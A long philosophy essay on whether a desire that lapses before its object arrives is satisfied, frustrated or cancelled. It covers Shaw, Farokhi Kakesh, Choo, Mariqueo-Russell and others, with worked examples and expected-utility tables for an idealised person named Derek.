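After losing his wish to eat, Tom either eats anyway to be polite or goes to bed without eating. On the standard view, his earlier desire to eat is satisfied in the first case and frustrated in the second. Intuitively, it is neither satisfied nor frustrated in either case. These verdicts contradict each other only if "satisfied" and "frustrated" have the same sense in the standard view as in the intuition.

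Suppose Tom eats with his host. If "satisfied" means that what he wanted is true, the standard view is right to call his desire satisfied, because he does eat, and the intuition is mistaken. If it means that his desire ended normally, the intuition is right that eating didn't satisfy it, because the desire was gone before the meal. This doesn't contradict the standard view, which is about whether the contents of desires are true, not how desires end. Shaw concludes that there only seems to be a contradiction because we shift from one sense to the other.

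To illustrate the sense in which a desire is satisfied when its content is true, Shaw returns to Tom, who no longer wants "Heroes" played at Alice's funeral, and supposes that someone plays it there by accident. Shaw suggests that once we know Tom has lost the desire, "Tom's desire" must refer to what he wanted, which came true, rather than to his state of mind.

This step is doubtful. We can say today that Tom's hunger last night was intense, even though it is gone, and Shaw himself discusses how a past desire ended. But he doesn't need the step. If we can still talk about Tom's old state of mind, it is satisfied in this sense too, because its content was that someone play "Heroes", and someone did.

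Shaw also considers the worry that a past desire may have no content, because on some theories a state of mind has a content only while it exists. Tom's desire would then have neither a true content nor a false one. That would give the outcome "neither", but it would do so for every past desire. The desire of the woman who left her estate to charity, for example, would have no content once she was dead, so it couldn't be satisfied in this sense when the charity received the money.

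The evening when Tom goes to bed is harder for Shaw. If "frustrated" just means "not satisfied", Tom's desire is frustrated in both senses, because he doesn't eat and the desire didn't end by his eating. Shaw accepts both results and says the intuition is false on either reading. So the intuition is correct in one sense when Tom eats with his host but in neither sense when he goes to bed, and we need some other explanation of why so many people share it.

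Shaw considers the possibility that "frustrated" means more than "not satisfied". Perhaps a desire is frustrated only if the person comes to feel frustrated in trying to satisfy it, or gives up trying. Tom's desire would then be neither satisfied nor frustrated, because he is neither trying to eat nor annoyed. Shaw thinks this would not harm the standard view, because its defenders could replace "frustrated" with "unsatisfied" and keep everything else.

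Changing the word doesn't remove the difficulty. The revised view puts a Tom who goes to bed hungry in the same class as a Tom who has lost his appetite by bedtime. Intuitively, something went wrong only for the first Tom's desire. The difference doesn't depend on his feeling frustrated, since he may be resigned to missing dinner and fall asleep calmly.

### How far normal endings reach

Farokhi Kakesh objects that the idea of a normal ending applies only to appetites. Shaw concentrates on these, though he thinks a wish to go swimming also comes and goes in the relevant way. Derek's body has no mechanism for satiating a wish to swim, so we would need another account of how such a wish normally ends.

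The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which the function of a desire is to produce actions, or to bring about its own satisfaction. On this theory, we could say that a desire ends normally if it ends because it has performed its function. Derek's wish to swim ends normally if it leads him to swim in the river and ends because he has swum, but not if a heavy dinner removes it. To avoid circularity, "satisfaction" in this theory must mean that the desire's content is true.

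But many desires don't end when people get what they want. A healthy person can go on wanting to be healthy, and that desire is satisfied the whole time. Other desires end before people get what they want. The woman's desire about her estate ends when she dies, before the charity receives anything, and Parfit's wish for the stranger on the train to succeed fades long before she succeeds. If we say these desires are satisfied, we must mean that what the person wanted came true.

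Shaw can accept this, since he claims only that some desires can be satisfied by ending normally. But if he extends the claim to Derek, he needs to explain why "satisfied" suggests that the desire ended normally when we talk about the swim, but only that what was desired came true when we talk about the will. A natural explanation is that Derek wanted to swim only if he still wanted to, whereas the woman wanted the money paid regardless. In that case the ambiguity of "satisfied" depends on the distinction between the two kinds of desire, so it doesn't replace that distinction.

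### Derek isn't frustrated, but his desire is

Farokhi Kakesh needs only two senses. A desire is semantically satisfied if its content is true. Agent satisfaction is the feeling of satisfaction the person may have when this happens, and there is a corresponding feeling of frustration. On her view, Derek's quiet evening frustrates his afternoon desire, and the swim with his friends satisfies it. These verdicts sound odd because Derek no longer cares about swimming and so feels neither satisfied nor frustrated, and we mistake this fact about him for a fact about his desire.

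Her main example is Jane, who as a girl wanted to be an actress when she was older, but outgrew the desire and forgot about it. Farokhi Kakesh says we only have to check whether Jane is an actress to find out whether the desire was satisfied. Jane isn't, so the desire is frustrated, although Jane herself is not.

This sounds reasonable, but perhaps only because Jane's ambition was like the young Parfit's wish to be a poet, which didn't depend on his continuing to have it. If on Friday Jane wanted pancakes on Sunday, but by Sunday she no longer wanted them, it would be much stranger to say that having toast instead frustrated her desire. Farokhi Kakesh stays neutral about whether the two kinds of desire really differ, and she means her account to cover both.

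She has good reasons for not defining the satisfaction of a desire in terms of feelings. A blindfolded person who wants chocolate cake may feel satisfied after eating something that tastes and smells just like it, but he hasn't had chocolate cake. People can also get exactly what they wanted and be disappointed. She also doesn't think that a frustrated past desire gives anyone a reason to act. Jane has no reason to go to drama school now, because people usually lose such desires by changing their minds and can then reasonably ignore them.

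The table compares the senses in Derek's four cases. It leaves out the sense in which his desire is satisfied when its content is true, because that sense gives the same results as the top row if a past desire keeps its content.

| What "satisfied" means | Kept and got | Kept and not got | Lapsed and got | Lapsed and not got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Derek wants is true | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
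| His desire ends in its normal way | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Derek feels satisfied (and "frustrated" means that he feels frustrated) | Usually satisfied | Usually frustrated | Neither | Neither |
| *Intuitive verdict* | *Satisfied* | *Frustrated* | *Neither* | *Neither* |

The row for feelings comes closest to the intuitive verdicts, which is some evidence for Farokhi Kakesh's diagnosis. There can be three outcomes for feelings even if there are only two for desires.

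Her verdict that Derek's swim with friends semantically satisfies his desire is hard to reconcile with her discussion of Jamie in the same paper. Jamie wants a Persian rug for his living room, and his mother gives him one made to hang on a wall. She suggests that we can find out what he really wants by asking him more questions, such as whether a stolen rug would do, or one that gave his family a fatal skin disease. If he says no, those rugs don't satisfy his desire, even though he asked only for "a Persian rug". We can question Derek in the same way. If we ask him in the afternoon whether a swim he no longer wanted would do, he will say no. By this test, his swim with friends isn't what he wanted, so it shouldn't satisfy his desire even semantically.

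Farokhi Kakesh couldn't reply that the content of a desire must leave out the person's state of mind, because she includes it when she discusses another of Persson's examples. A man wants to sign an insurance policy to calm his nerves, and signs one without realising it. She says he wanted to sign it knowingly, so his desire isn't satisfied. If Derek similarly wanted a swim that he would want at the time, his desire is frustrated on both of the evenings when it lapses. The standard view allows this, but then the content of his desire is "I still want to swim, and I swim", and Derek doesn't seem to want his wish to last.

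### Which sense counts?

William Lycan takes the opposite side, writing in a 2012 paper quoted by Farokhi Kakesh that "it is what we do ordinarily call satisfaction that counts, not semantic satisfaction". Shaw thinks that normal ending is part of what Lycan means by ordinary satisfaction. Lycan nevertheless argues, in *In What Sense is Desire a Propositional Attitude?*, that the content of a desire is a proposition, though it works differently from the content of a belief in several important ways.

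Which sense counts may depend on the purpose. The philosopher Chris Heathwood points out that the simplest desire-satisfaction theory of well-being doesn't require anyone to feel satisfied, so an intuition based only on Derek's feelings doesn't help us apply it. Feelings may matter more when we ask which desires are worth having. *Desire's Own Reasons* argues that the reasons for having a desire are considerations about whether satisfying it would also satisfy the person. On that view, Derek's expectation that he would find an unwanted swim unsatisfying is relevant to whether he should want one, but it needn't be relevant to what would satisfy the desire he has.

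If feelings explain the "neither" verdicts, we shouldn't reach those verdicts in cases where feelings play no part. Imagine a football fan who is about to leave for a remote research station and will never hear the result of this year's final. She wants her team to win, provided that she still supports them then. If she does, a win satisfies her desire and a defeat frustrates it, though she feels nothing either way. If she has lost interest by the day of the match, it still seems odd to say that a defeat frustrates the desire she had when she left. After a win, we might say that her old wish came true, which suggests that Shaw and Farokhi Kakesh are right that "satisfied" can mean just that. But feelings can't explain why a defeat doesn't seem to frustrate her desire, because she never learns the result.

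Farokhi Kakesh could reply that we reach the verdict by imagining how the fan would feel if she did hear the result, and that may well be true. But the fan would be upset to hear of a defeat only if she still wanted her team to win. If we do reach the verdict this way, it depends on whether her desire lasted, which is what McDaniel and Bradley think determines whether a desire applies.

We also reach "neither" verdicts about things other than desires. Lycan compares conditional desires with conditional obligations. Suppose a driver has a duty to report any accident she has. After a year without accidents, it would be odd to say that she had either carried out or breached this duty, however she feels. Similarly, a bet that is off is neither won nor lost. These comparisons don't prove that desires can be cancelled, but they make it less likely that the verdict about Derek is just a confusion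 about his feelings.

### Judging by what people are disposed to do

If "satisfied" is ambiguous, a test that doesn't rely on our intuitions about the word might be better. Grant and Phillips-Brown devised one for a different problem. In Delia Graff Fara's *Specifying Desires* (2012), Fiona truly says that she wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow wouldn't satisfy her desire. Some philosophers reject this intuition and say that the minnow would satisfy Fiona's desire without satisfying Fiona. Grant and Phillips-Brown therefore look at what people are disposed to do. Their principle is that if someone has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where p is true, they are disposed to do what they believe will bring about p.

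Applied to Millie and her spoiled milk, the argument runs:

1. If Millie has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where she drinks milk, she is disposed to do what she believes will bring it about that she drinks milk.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. She isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes that this would bring it about that she drinks milk.
4. So she wants to drink milk, but has no desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where she drinks milk.

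Grant and Phillips-Brown use the case of Trina to answer the objection that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but is held back by her wish not to be sick. Trina wants a tree planted today to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's David, but the only trees available are bonsais. If someone offers to plant one for her, at no cost or trouble, she doesn't care whether they do. No competing desire is holding her back, so she has no disposition to get a bonsai planted.

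Desires about what happens after one's death also count against the suggestion that people are really disposed to seek feelings of satisfaction. Suppose someone works to make their name live on after their death, and feels satisfied only by success, never by trying. They know they will feel nothing when they succeed, because they will be dead, but they are disposed to do the work anyway.

Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that what would satisfy a desire like Millie's is more specific than her words suggest, perhaps only her drinking fresh milk. They leave open whether the desire's content is also more specific, and they don't argue for a third outcome. The following extension of their test to Derek isn't taken from the literature. Suppose at four o'clock Derek wants to swim at moonrise, but thinks dinner will probably put him off. He already has a lift to the river if he still wants to go.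 A friend now offers, free of charge, to make sure he swims even if he no longer wants to. Derek expects that he wouldn't mind an unwanted swim, but wouldn't see any point in it.

If Derek's desire is satisfied in exactly the situations where he swims, he should be disposed to accept the offer, because it makes a swim much more likely. But the offer only adds a swim on an evening when he no longer wants one, and he is as indifferent to that as Trina is to the bonsai. So "I swim" doesn't state what would satisfy his desire. Making the content more specific, as one might for Millie by specifying fresh milk, doesn't help. If the content were "I still want to swim, and I swim", he should be disposed to protect his wish from the heavy dinner, and he isn't. If it were the material conditional "if I still want to swim, I swim", he should be disposed to take a pill that removes the wish. The example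 only needs Derek to think he will probably lose the desire. If he were certain, he might stop wanting to swim at once, and then his lack of interest in the offer wouldn't be evidence about what satisfies the desire.

The best reply is that the principle holds only if other things are equal. Grant and Phillips-Brown allow for such a clause to cover, for example, people who are unaware of a desire or unable to satisfy it. A defender of the standard view could extend it to people who expect to lose the desire. Perhaps a swim would satisfy Derek's desire whether or not the desire lasts, but he doesn't bother to provide for desires he will have lost. His indifference would then show how little he cares about satisfying a past desire, not what would satisfy it. This fits Farokhi Kakesh's claim that whether a past desire is satisfied is a separate question from whether anyone has a reason to satisfy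 it.

The reply is coherent and preserves the standard view. But expecting to lose a desire doesn't always make people indifferent to what they wanted. The woman who makes a will also expects to lose her desire, yet she hires a lawyer to make sure the charity is paid. The defender has to explain why the expectation makes Derek indifferent but not her. The obvious answer is again that Derek wanted to swim only if he would still want to. Even if his desire has a simple content and two outcomes, we still need that condition to explain what he does.

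Neither defence settles what a planner should aim at. Suppose the friend wants to respect Derek's afternoon desire. If she aims to make its content true, she will get him into the river whether he wants to go or not. If she aims at his feeling satisfied, a convincing illusion of a swim will be enough, like the imitation chocolate cake. If she aims at a normal ending, she should keep him away from the heavy dinner so that the desire survives until he swims. Derek didn't ask her to do any of these things. Farokhi Kakesh could fairly reply that her account was never meant as advice, but the friend then needs another rule for which lapsed desires to act on, and that rule has to treat Derek's swim differently from the woman's will.

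## Counting these desires towards how well a life goes

Derek's friend needs a rule for which lapsed desires to act on. Desire-satisfaction theorists need one too, because they must decide what a desire contributes to someone's well-being if the person no longer has it when it is fulfilled or frustrated.

### Scoring a cancelled desire

If a desire like Derek's is cancelled when its condition fails, the natural score for it is zero. In *Desires with Presuppositions*, Yetter Chappell calls this the obvious way for a utilitarian to treat cancelled desires. Fulfilled desires have positive value, thwarted desires have negative value, and cancelled desires have none. If Derek's wish to swim has a strength of 5 and he keeps it, it adds 5 to his well-being when he swims and subtracts 5 when a storm stops him. If he loses the wish, it adds and subtracts nothing, whether or not he swims.

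The choice of score makes a large difference over time. Suppose Derek has ten such wishes in a month, each with a strength of 2. He keeps three and gets what he wanted, and he loses the other seven and doesn't get what they were for. If the lapsed wishes score zero, the month's total is 6. If they are frustrated, as when the content is "I still want it, and I get it", the total is 6 − 14 = −8. If they are satisfied, as on the material conditional, the total is 6 + 14 = 20. Only the first total seems right for a month in which three small things went well and nothing went badly.

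Yetter Chappell also suggests using the rule in reverse. If it doesn't matter at all that a desire is thwarted, that might be a sign that the desire was conditional and has been cancelled. But a past desire can fail to matter for other reasons, as Parfit's unconditional wish to be a poet seems to. It is safer to establish what the person wanted before deciding how the desire counts towards their well-being.

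Some frustrated desires may also deserve a score of zero. According to Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Daniel Pallies divides desires into attractions and aversions, and argues that failing to get something we are attracted to doesn't make us worse off and avoiding something we are averse to doesn't make us better off. Derek's wish to swim looks like an attraction. If so, his quiet evening with a book doesn't make him worse off, even if it frustrates the wish. But the storm doesn't make him worse off either, although he still longs to swim, and the swim he takes out of politeness still counts as a benefit unless his wish has been cancelled.

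### Serving dead wishes

Richard Brandt raised an objection to desire-satisfaction theories in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Suppose his six-year-old son decides that he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If we ought to satisfy as many as we can of the desires a person has over a lifetime, we should apparently count this one, even if by fifty he no longer cares about roller coasters. Brandt thought we would feel almost no need to attend to it, and pointed out that we also ignore our own past desires.

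A common reply is that the boy's desire is conditional on its own persistence, so if he outgrows it, it is cancelled and his father has no obligation to fulfil it. This reply works only if a cancelled desire counts as zero towards how well the boy's life goes. If outgrowing a desire frustrated it, the theorist would have to count a loss for nearly everything people want as children and later forget.

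It also works only for desires that really are conditional. *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (Sarch 2013) quotes a remark from *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (Bykvist 2003) that preferences expressing ideals don't seem to be conditional in this way. Sarch discusses another of Brandt's cases, in which an atheist has wanted all his life to have no priest at his deathbed, but asks for one when he is dying. If someone had asked him at forty whether he would still want no priest if he later begged for one, he might well have said that this was exactly what he was afraid of. His old wish therefore isn't cancelled when he loses it, and either that wish or his new one will be frustrated, depending on whether a priest comes.

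We might try to cancel the atheist's late desire instead. Perhaps everything he wants is conditional on his not wanting it merely because he is old and confused. Sarch replies that we can describe the case so that the late desire has no such condition. The conflict is then between two unconditional desires, one past and one present.

Philosophers disagree about which of the two matters for his well-being. Phil Bricker argues that all of a person's preferences, past, present and future, count towards what it is prudent for them to do, so the old wish counts against having the priest. Bricker also describes a man who achieves every goal of his youth and then, in old age, looks back on it all with disgust. On Bricker's view, the regret makes this man's life go worse, because his life no longer matches what he wants it to have been.

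Heathwood and Bykvist side with the dying man. Heathwood says that if long-gone desires count, a desire-satisfaction theory can be as paternalistic as a theory on which certain things are good for us whatever we want. Bykvist thinks we should respect the autonomy of "person-stages", meaning people as they are at particular times. On the version of the theory that Sarch draws from Bykvist's work, a preference about some time in one's life counts only if one's preferences at that time support it. This rules out the atheist's old wish about his deathbed, because on his deathbed he wants a priest. But it also rules out the regretful man's wish about his youth, because as a young man he was glad to pursue his goals. Sarch thinks this is the wrong result for anyone who believes that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well.

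Sarch defends a view close to Bricker's, on which the atheist's old wish counts. He grants that this sounds implausible but argues that a desire-satisfaction theorist should accept it. He suggests that we experience our present selves much more vividly than we remember our childhood selves, so we care more about what is good for us now. This could explain why we are reluctant to serve old wishes, even if serving them would sometimes add more to a life as a whole. He also rejects the compromise of giving past desires less weight the older they are, because for any discount, we can describe a similar case in which the old desire still outweighs the present ones.

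H. E. Baber holds that fulfilling an unconditional past desire contributes to a person's well-being even though they no longer have the desire. Narita (2013) argued in *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk at an Oxford conference, that desire-satisfaction theorists have to reject this view. The dispute concerns only unconditional desires, since both sides can agree that nobody benefits from the fulfilment of a past desire that was conditional on their still having it. One way to support Narita's conclusion is to ask when the benefit would occur.

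### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

People have good days and bad years, so a theory of well-being should be able to say when things go well for someone. This is easy if the person wants something and has it at the same time. It is harder if they want it at one time and it happens at another. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, compares the main answers, which include the following:

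- Dale Dorsey holds that the person benefits when they have the desire, even if its object comes about much later.
- Baber holds that they benefit when the object comes about, even if this is before their birth or after their death.
- Eden Lin's view is that they benefit at whichever of these times is later.
- Concurrentists, including Heathwood, hold that they benefit only while they both have the desire and have what they want.

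We can apply these rules to Derek's afternoon desire, assuming for now that it is an unconditional desire to swim at moonrise, so nothing can cancel it. Choo states the rules for benefits, and in the table we extend them to losses by treating moonrise as the time of the missed swim.

| Rule | Kept and got | Kept and not got | Lapsed and got | Lapsed and not got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of desire (Dorsey) | Benefit while he wants to swim | Loss while he wants to swim | Benefit in the afternoon | Loss in the afternoon |
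| Time of object (Baber) | Benefit at moonrise | Loss at moonrise | Benefit at moonrise | Loss at moonrise |
| Later of the two (Lin) | Benefit at moonrise | Loss at moonrise | Benefit at moonrise | Loss at moonrise |
| Only when they overlap (concurrentism) | Benefit at moonrise | Loss at moonrise | Nothing | Nothing |
| *Any of these rules, if a lapsed desire is cancelled* | *Benefit* | *Loss* | *Nothing* | *Nothing* |

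Concurrentists get the scores in the bottom row without a third outcome. They can say, with Shaw and Farokhi Kakesh, that Derek's swim with friends satisfies his old desire and his evening at home frustrates it, and add that neither affects his well-being because he no longer has the desire. Dorsey, Baber and Lin can't say this, so to avoid counting the quiet evening as a loss, they need Derek's desire to be cancelled, or some other reason to leave it out. Bradley himself has since suggested that concurrentism is the most plausible rule for a desire-satisfaction theorist. If he is right, the theory of well-being doesn't need cancellation for desires like Derek's, although it may still need cancellation for desires with other conditions, such as the child's wish about Santa.

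The drawback of concurrentism is that it treats every lapsed desire the same way. On this view, the woman who left her estate to charity doesn't benefit when the charity receives the money, and Parfit's failure to become a poet doesn't harm him after the age of twenty-four. Cancellation, by contrast, distinguishes these desires from Derek's.

#### Why a lapsed desire might never benefit anyone

Choo defends a rule of his own that agrees with concurrentism about Derek. It rests on two principles. One, from Dorsey, is that a person doesn't benefit at a time unless they have the relevant desire at that time. The thought behind it is that what is good for us shouldn't leave us cold. The other, from Lin, is that nobody receives a benefit until all the necessary conditions for it have been met. An academic whose tenure will be approved next month, for example, doesn't have tenure yet. For Derek's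 swim with friends, the principles combine like this:

1. Derek can't benefit at moonrise or later, because he no longer wants to swim. (Dorsey's principle.)
2. He can't benefit before moonrise, because he hasn't swum yet. (Lin's principle.)
3. So there is no time at which he benefits.
4. If he benefits at all, he benefits at some time.
5. So he doesn't benefit.

Choo gives the example of Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan one day. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, and at thirty his employer happens to post him there. Choo finds it implausible that living in Japan is good for Gary at thirty, when he doesn't care, or that it was good for him at twenty-one, when he hadn't gone. This argument doesn't depend on whether Gary's desire was conditional.

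Several philosophers objected to Choo that Gary's desire was probably conditional on his continuing to have it, in which case none of the rules implies that he benefits. Choo replies that some desires about the future are unconditional. Choo himself, for example, wants to take care of his wife when they are old, whether or not he will still want to then. Even if Gary's desire was like this, Choo says, Gary doesn't seem to benefit. And if all desires about the future were conditional, none could be satisfied after the person had lost it, which is what Choo's rule implies anyway.

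The last step covers benefits but not losses. Choo says that if Gary's desire is conditional, it isn't satisfied, because he no longer has it at thirty. But an unsatisfied desire could be either frustrated or cancelled. If Gary's is frustrated, then on Dorsey's rule his twenties went worse than they would have without the desire, even though he lost it only because his interests changed. So a theorist who accepts Dorsey's rule and wants conditional desires to be harmless when they lapse must treat them as cancelled rather than frustrated.

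Defenders of Dorsey's rule can also resist Lin's principle. Donald Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying a desire we no longer have improves our past well-being. Later events can determine what was true earlier. For example, a shooting turns out to have been a killing if the victim later dies. In the same way, if Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, her desire is already satisfied in 2025. Choo answers that by this reasoning her desire was satisfied in 1999, since it was true even then that she would have the desire and would become pregnant. He thinks anyone who allows the pregnancy to be in the future, but not the desire, has to explain the difference. Dorsey's principle seems to explain it, at least for benefits. If nothing is good for Eve at a time when she doesn't want it, she must have the desire when she benefits,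 but she need not be pregnant then. Choo accepts that principle himself, so he needs independent support for Lin's principle.

The fourth line of the argument is also open to doubt, since Gary's life as a whole may go better because he got to live in Japan, even if no part of it does. Choo objects that it would be odd for a benefit to occur at no particular time when both the desire and its object occur at particular times, and he doesn't find it intuitive that Gary benefits at all. He acknowledges that not everyone shares his intuitions. The case of the will is a stronger challenge to them, since many people think it matters to the woman herself whether the charity receives the money. Choo suggests that we look for another reason to honour the wishes of the dead, and mentions Dorsey's proposal that these wishes give us reasons of friendship.

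#### Desires about the past

Choo's rule differs from concurrentism when the desired event comes before the desire. At university Helen loves karaoke and doesn't care how well she sings. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, this is good for her at fifty, when she has the desire. Both of his principles allow this, because by then she has sung and she wants to have sung well. Strict concurrentism implies that she gains nothing and that the man who is disgusted by his youth loses nothing.

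Dorsey and others also accuse concurrentists of treating time and space differently for no reason. Choo imagines that he is in Singapore while his wife is an astronaut on the Moon. Desire-satisfaction theorists agree that it is bad for him if she cheats on him there, despite the distance, so why should it matter if a desire and its object are far apart in time? Bradley replies that we talk about how well someone is doing at a time, but not at a place. Choo thinks this misses the point, because we can ask whether distance prevents a benefit without asking where or when the benefit happens. This dispute doesn't directly affect Derek's case. His desire is about the future, and concurrentists can exclude it because he has lost it, not because moonrise is several hours away.

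Lin's rule allows Helen to benefit at fifty, but it also has Gary benefit at thirty. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* adds that the rule gives implausible answers about how much a satisfied desire benefits someone. This could happen if benefits build up over time. On Lin's rule, someone who has wanted for years to reach a summit would then benefit only at the moment they reach it, whereas someone who wants to have reached it would benefit for as long as they go on wanting this.

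Some concurrentists also require awareness. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that a person benefits only while they are aware both that they want something and that they have it. This is meant to explain why Parfit gains nothing if the stranger on the train recovers without Parfit hearing of it. The requirement makes no difference when Derek keeps his desire and swims, since he knows that he is swimming and that he wants to. But the football fan at the remote research station would gain nothing from her team's win, even if she still supported them. People drawn to desire-satisfaction theories because they allow things to be good or bad for us without our knowledge will find this hard to accept.

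### Can changing preferences give a stable standard?

So far the conflict has been between what a person wanted earlier and what they want later. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) discusses a harder conflict, in which a person's preferences depend on which life they lead. Suppose a woman will prefer to be single if she marries, and will prefer to be married if she stays single. If we judge each life by the preferences she would have while leading it, marriage is worse if she marries, and single life is worse if she doesn't. Her preferences are supposed to be the standard for comparing the two lives, but they change with the life she leads.

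Treating her desires as conditional on their own persistence doesn't help. It may cancel a desire for marriage that she had before the wedding and lost afterwards. But in each life she would still have the preferences that cause the trouble, so nothing cancels them. Concurrentism doesn't help either, for the same reason.

Bykvist concludes that how someone would have felt about a life if they had never led it is irrelevant to what is prudent for them. Some invented figures illustrate how this could restore a single ranking.

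| | How she would rate marriage | How she would rate single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 6 |
| If she stays single | 7 | 3 |

In each row, she rates the life she isn't leading higher. If we ignore her ratings of that life, the remaining ratings are 4 for marriage when she is married and 3 for single life when she is single. Marriage then comes out slightly better, whichever life she leads. This comparison assumes that a 4 means the same whether she is married or single, which is a strong assumption if marriage would change what she cares about. Ignoring those ratings also means that her complaint that single life would have been better doesn't affect how well her marriage is going, except by lowering her rating of the marriage.

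### Weighting desires by strength and duration

Preferences also change in strength within a single life. The view Mariqueo-Russell calls simple concurrentism uses the strength a desire has when it is fulfilled or frustrated. This gives it an advantage over McDaniel and Bradley's account in handling fading desires. Suppose Derek's wish to swim falls steadily from 10 in the afternoon to 1 at moonrise, when a storm keeps him at home. He loses 1, or nothing if the wish has faded completely by then. The difference between having a faint wish left and having none is therefore small, whereas on McDaniel and Bradley's account it is large.

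Mariqueo-Russell thinks the rule gives the wrong results for other desires. A driver in a rage may want very strongly, for a minute or two, to shout at another motorist, while his wish to finish his book has been moderate for years. Simple concurrentism implies that he gains more by shouting than by finishing the book. It also implies that if his interest in the book dips just before he writes the last word, finishing it does him much less good than it would have moments earlier.

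A concurrentist could reply that the angry wish only feels strong. We have good reasons to distinguish how strong a desire feels from how strong it is. Someone can forget for a week that they want to pay off a credit card, and people strongly want to keep their jobs while feeling nothing about it most of the time. But Mariqueo-Russell points out that this distinction doesn't rule out desires that really are strong but brief, or sudden dips in long-standing desires.

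Another difficulty is that a desire can change in strength while it is being fulfilled. The desire to ride a roller coaster, for example, might do so several times during the ride. Heathwood suggests treating such a desire as a series of very short ones, each with a single strength. Mariqueo-Russell calculates that if each lasts a second, a person who wants to play a ninety-minute game of football and does so has 5,400 desires fulfilled, but may have only one fulfilled by reaching the summit of Everest. The game then does the person far more good, unless the desire to reach the summit is enormously stronger.

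Mariqueo-Russell's alternative uses a desire's average strength over its lifetime, and gives it more weight the longer the person has held it. One way to combine the two is to multiply average strength by a duration weight that grows more slowly as time passes, so that a weak wish held for decades doesn't outweigh everything else. If the wish to shout has an average strength of 9 and a duration weight of 1, it scores 9, while a wish to finish the book with an average strength of 4 and a duration weight of 5 scores 20. These weights are illustrative, and a full theory would need a rule for setting them.

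It seems to follow that we should put off satisfying our desires so that we hold them for longer, and Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for some desires. The wish to climb Everest before one dies may begin as a whim and become a central aim, so that fulfilling it later is worth more. Waiting to drink when thirsty is different, because it prolongs the discomfort and the thirsty person wants water now. If someone wants to go for a walk at some time before sunset and hasn't gone by noon, their desire is in what Mariqueo-Russell calls a state of anticipation, and isn't yet frustrated. He cites McDaniel and Bradley's cancelled desires as a precedent for this state. Unlike cancellation, anticipation is temporary, and by sunset the desire will have been fulfilled or frustrated if the person keeps it.

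Averaging also means that a desire that triples in strength before it is fulfilled counts the same as one that falls to a third of its strength, if they last equally long and have the same average strength. Many people would expect the growing desire to count for more. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that this is because fulfilling it usually feels better and, since most of us also want to feel satisfied, often fulfills an extra desire.

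Mariqueo-Russell doesn't take a side on whether lapsed desires count, and says his weighting is compatible with either answer. For those who think they don't count, he offers an extra clause saying that only desires that exist at the same time as their objects improve well-being. Simple concurrentists don't need this clause, because a lapsed desire has no strength left at the time of its object. As he words it, the clause covers improvements but not losses. When Derek loses his wish and stays at home, the wish still has an average strength of about 5 from the afternoon, so the evening could count as a loss of that size. To avoid this, the theorist can extend the clause to frustrated desires or treat the wish as cancelled. But then the sharp difference between a faint wish and no wish returns. If Derek's wish has fallen from 10 to 1 when the storm comes, its full average strength of 5.5 counts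 against him, but if the wish has just disappeared, nothing does.

Weighting by duration makes the atheist's case harder for theorists who count lapsed desires. He has wanted no priest for decades and has wanted one for only a few days, so his new wish would have to be much stronger than the old one ever was for a visit from the priest to be better for him on balance. The same difficulty arises with other ideals that people hold for most of their lives and then abandon. Weighting by duration gives these ideals the most extra weight, and they are seldom conditional on their own persistence, so cancellation rarely removes them from the total.

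## What an agent does under each account

A theory of well-being usually scores a life after the fact. An agent that acts on such scores in advance can also affect them, because its actions may change what it later wants. Derek's wish to swim is more likely to last if he skips dinner, and it will disappear if he takes the pill. An account of fulfilment that seems harmless when used to score a life afterwards may therefore give an agent a motive to protect its desires or get rid of them.

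This section compares the accounts using an idealised Derek, whose utility function gives each outcome a number and who always chooses the action with the highest number on average. He scores +10 if his afternoon desire is satisfied, −10 if it is frustrated and 0 if it is cancelled, minus anything he has paid. The scores and the calculations based on them don't come from the literature unless a source is named.

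The three main accounts differ only in how they score a lapsed desire. On the conjunctive account, the content of the desire is "I still want to swim, and I swim". On the material account, it is "if I still want to, I swim". The third account, the cancelling account, is McDaniel and Bradley's.

| Account | Kept and got | Kept and not got | Lapsed and got | Lapsed and not got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
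| Conjunctive | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Material | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cancelling | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

### Buying a ticket

Suppose Derek can pay 4 for a ticket to an organised night swim. He never wastes a ticket, so if he buys one he will swim at moonrise whether or not he still wants to. Without a ticket he won't swim. Let q be the chance that his desire lasts until moonrise.

- On the conjunctive account, he expects 10q − 10(1 − q) − 4 = 20q − 14 with the ticket and −10 without it.
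- On the material account, he expects 10 − 4 = 6 with the ticket and −10q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 20q without it.
- On the cancelling account, he expects 10q − 4 with the ticket and −10q without it.

On all three accounts, buying the ticket is better than not buying it by 20q − 4, so Derek buys it exactly when q is above 0.2. The difference is the same because each account gives a lapsed desire the same score whether or not he swims. The ticket helps only if the desire lasts, in which case it raises the score from −10 to 10. We therefore can't tell from Derek's purchases whether his lapsed desires count as frustrated, satisfied or cancelled.

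Other contents of the desire do lead to different purchases. If the content is simply "I swim", Derek buys the ticket whatever q is. If it is "I swim if and only if I still want to", he buys only when q is above 0.6, because the ticket makes things worse for him if the desire lapses.

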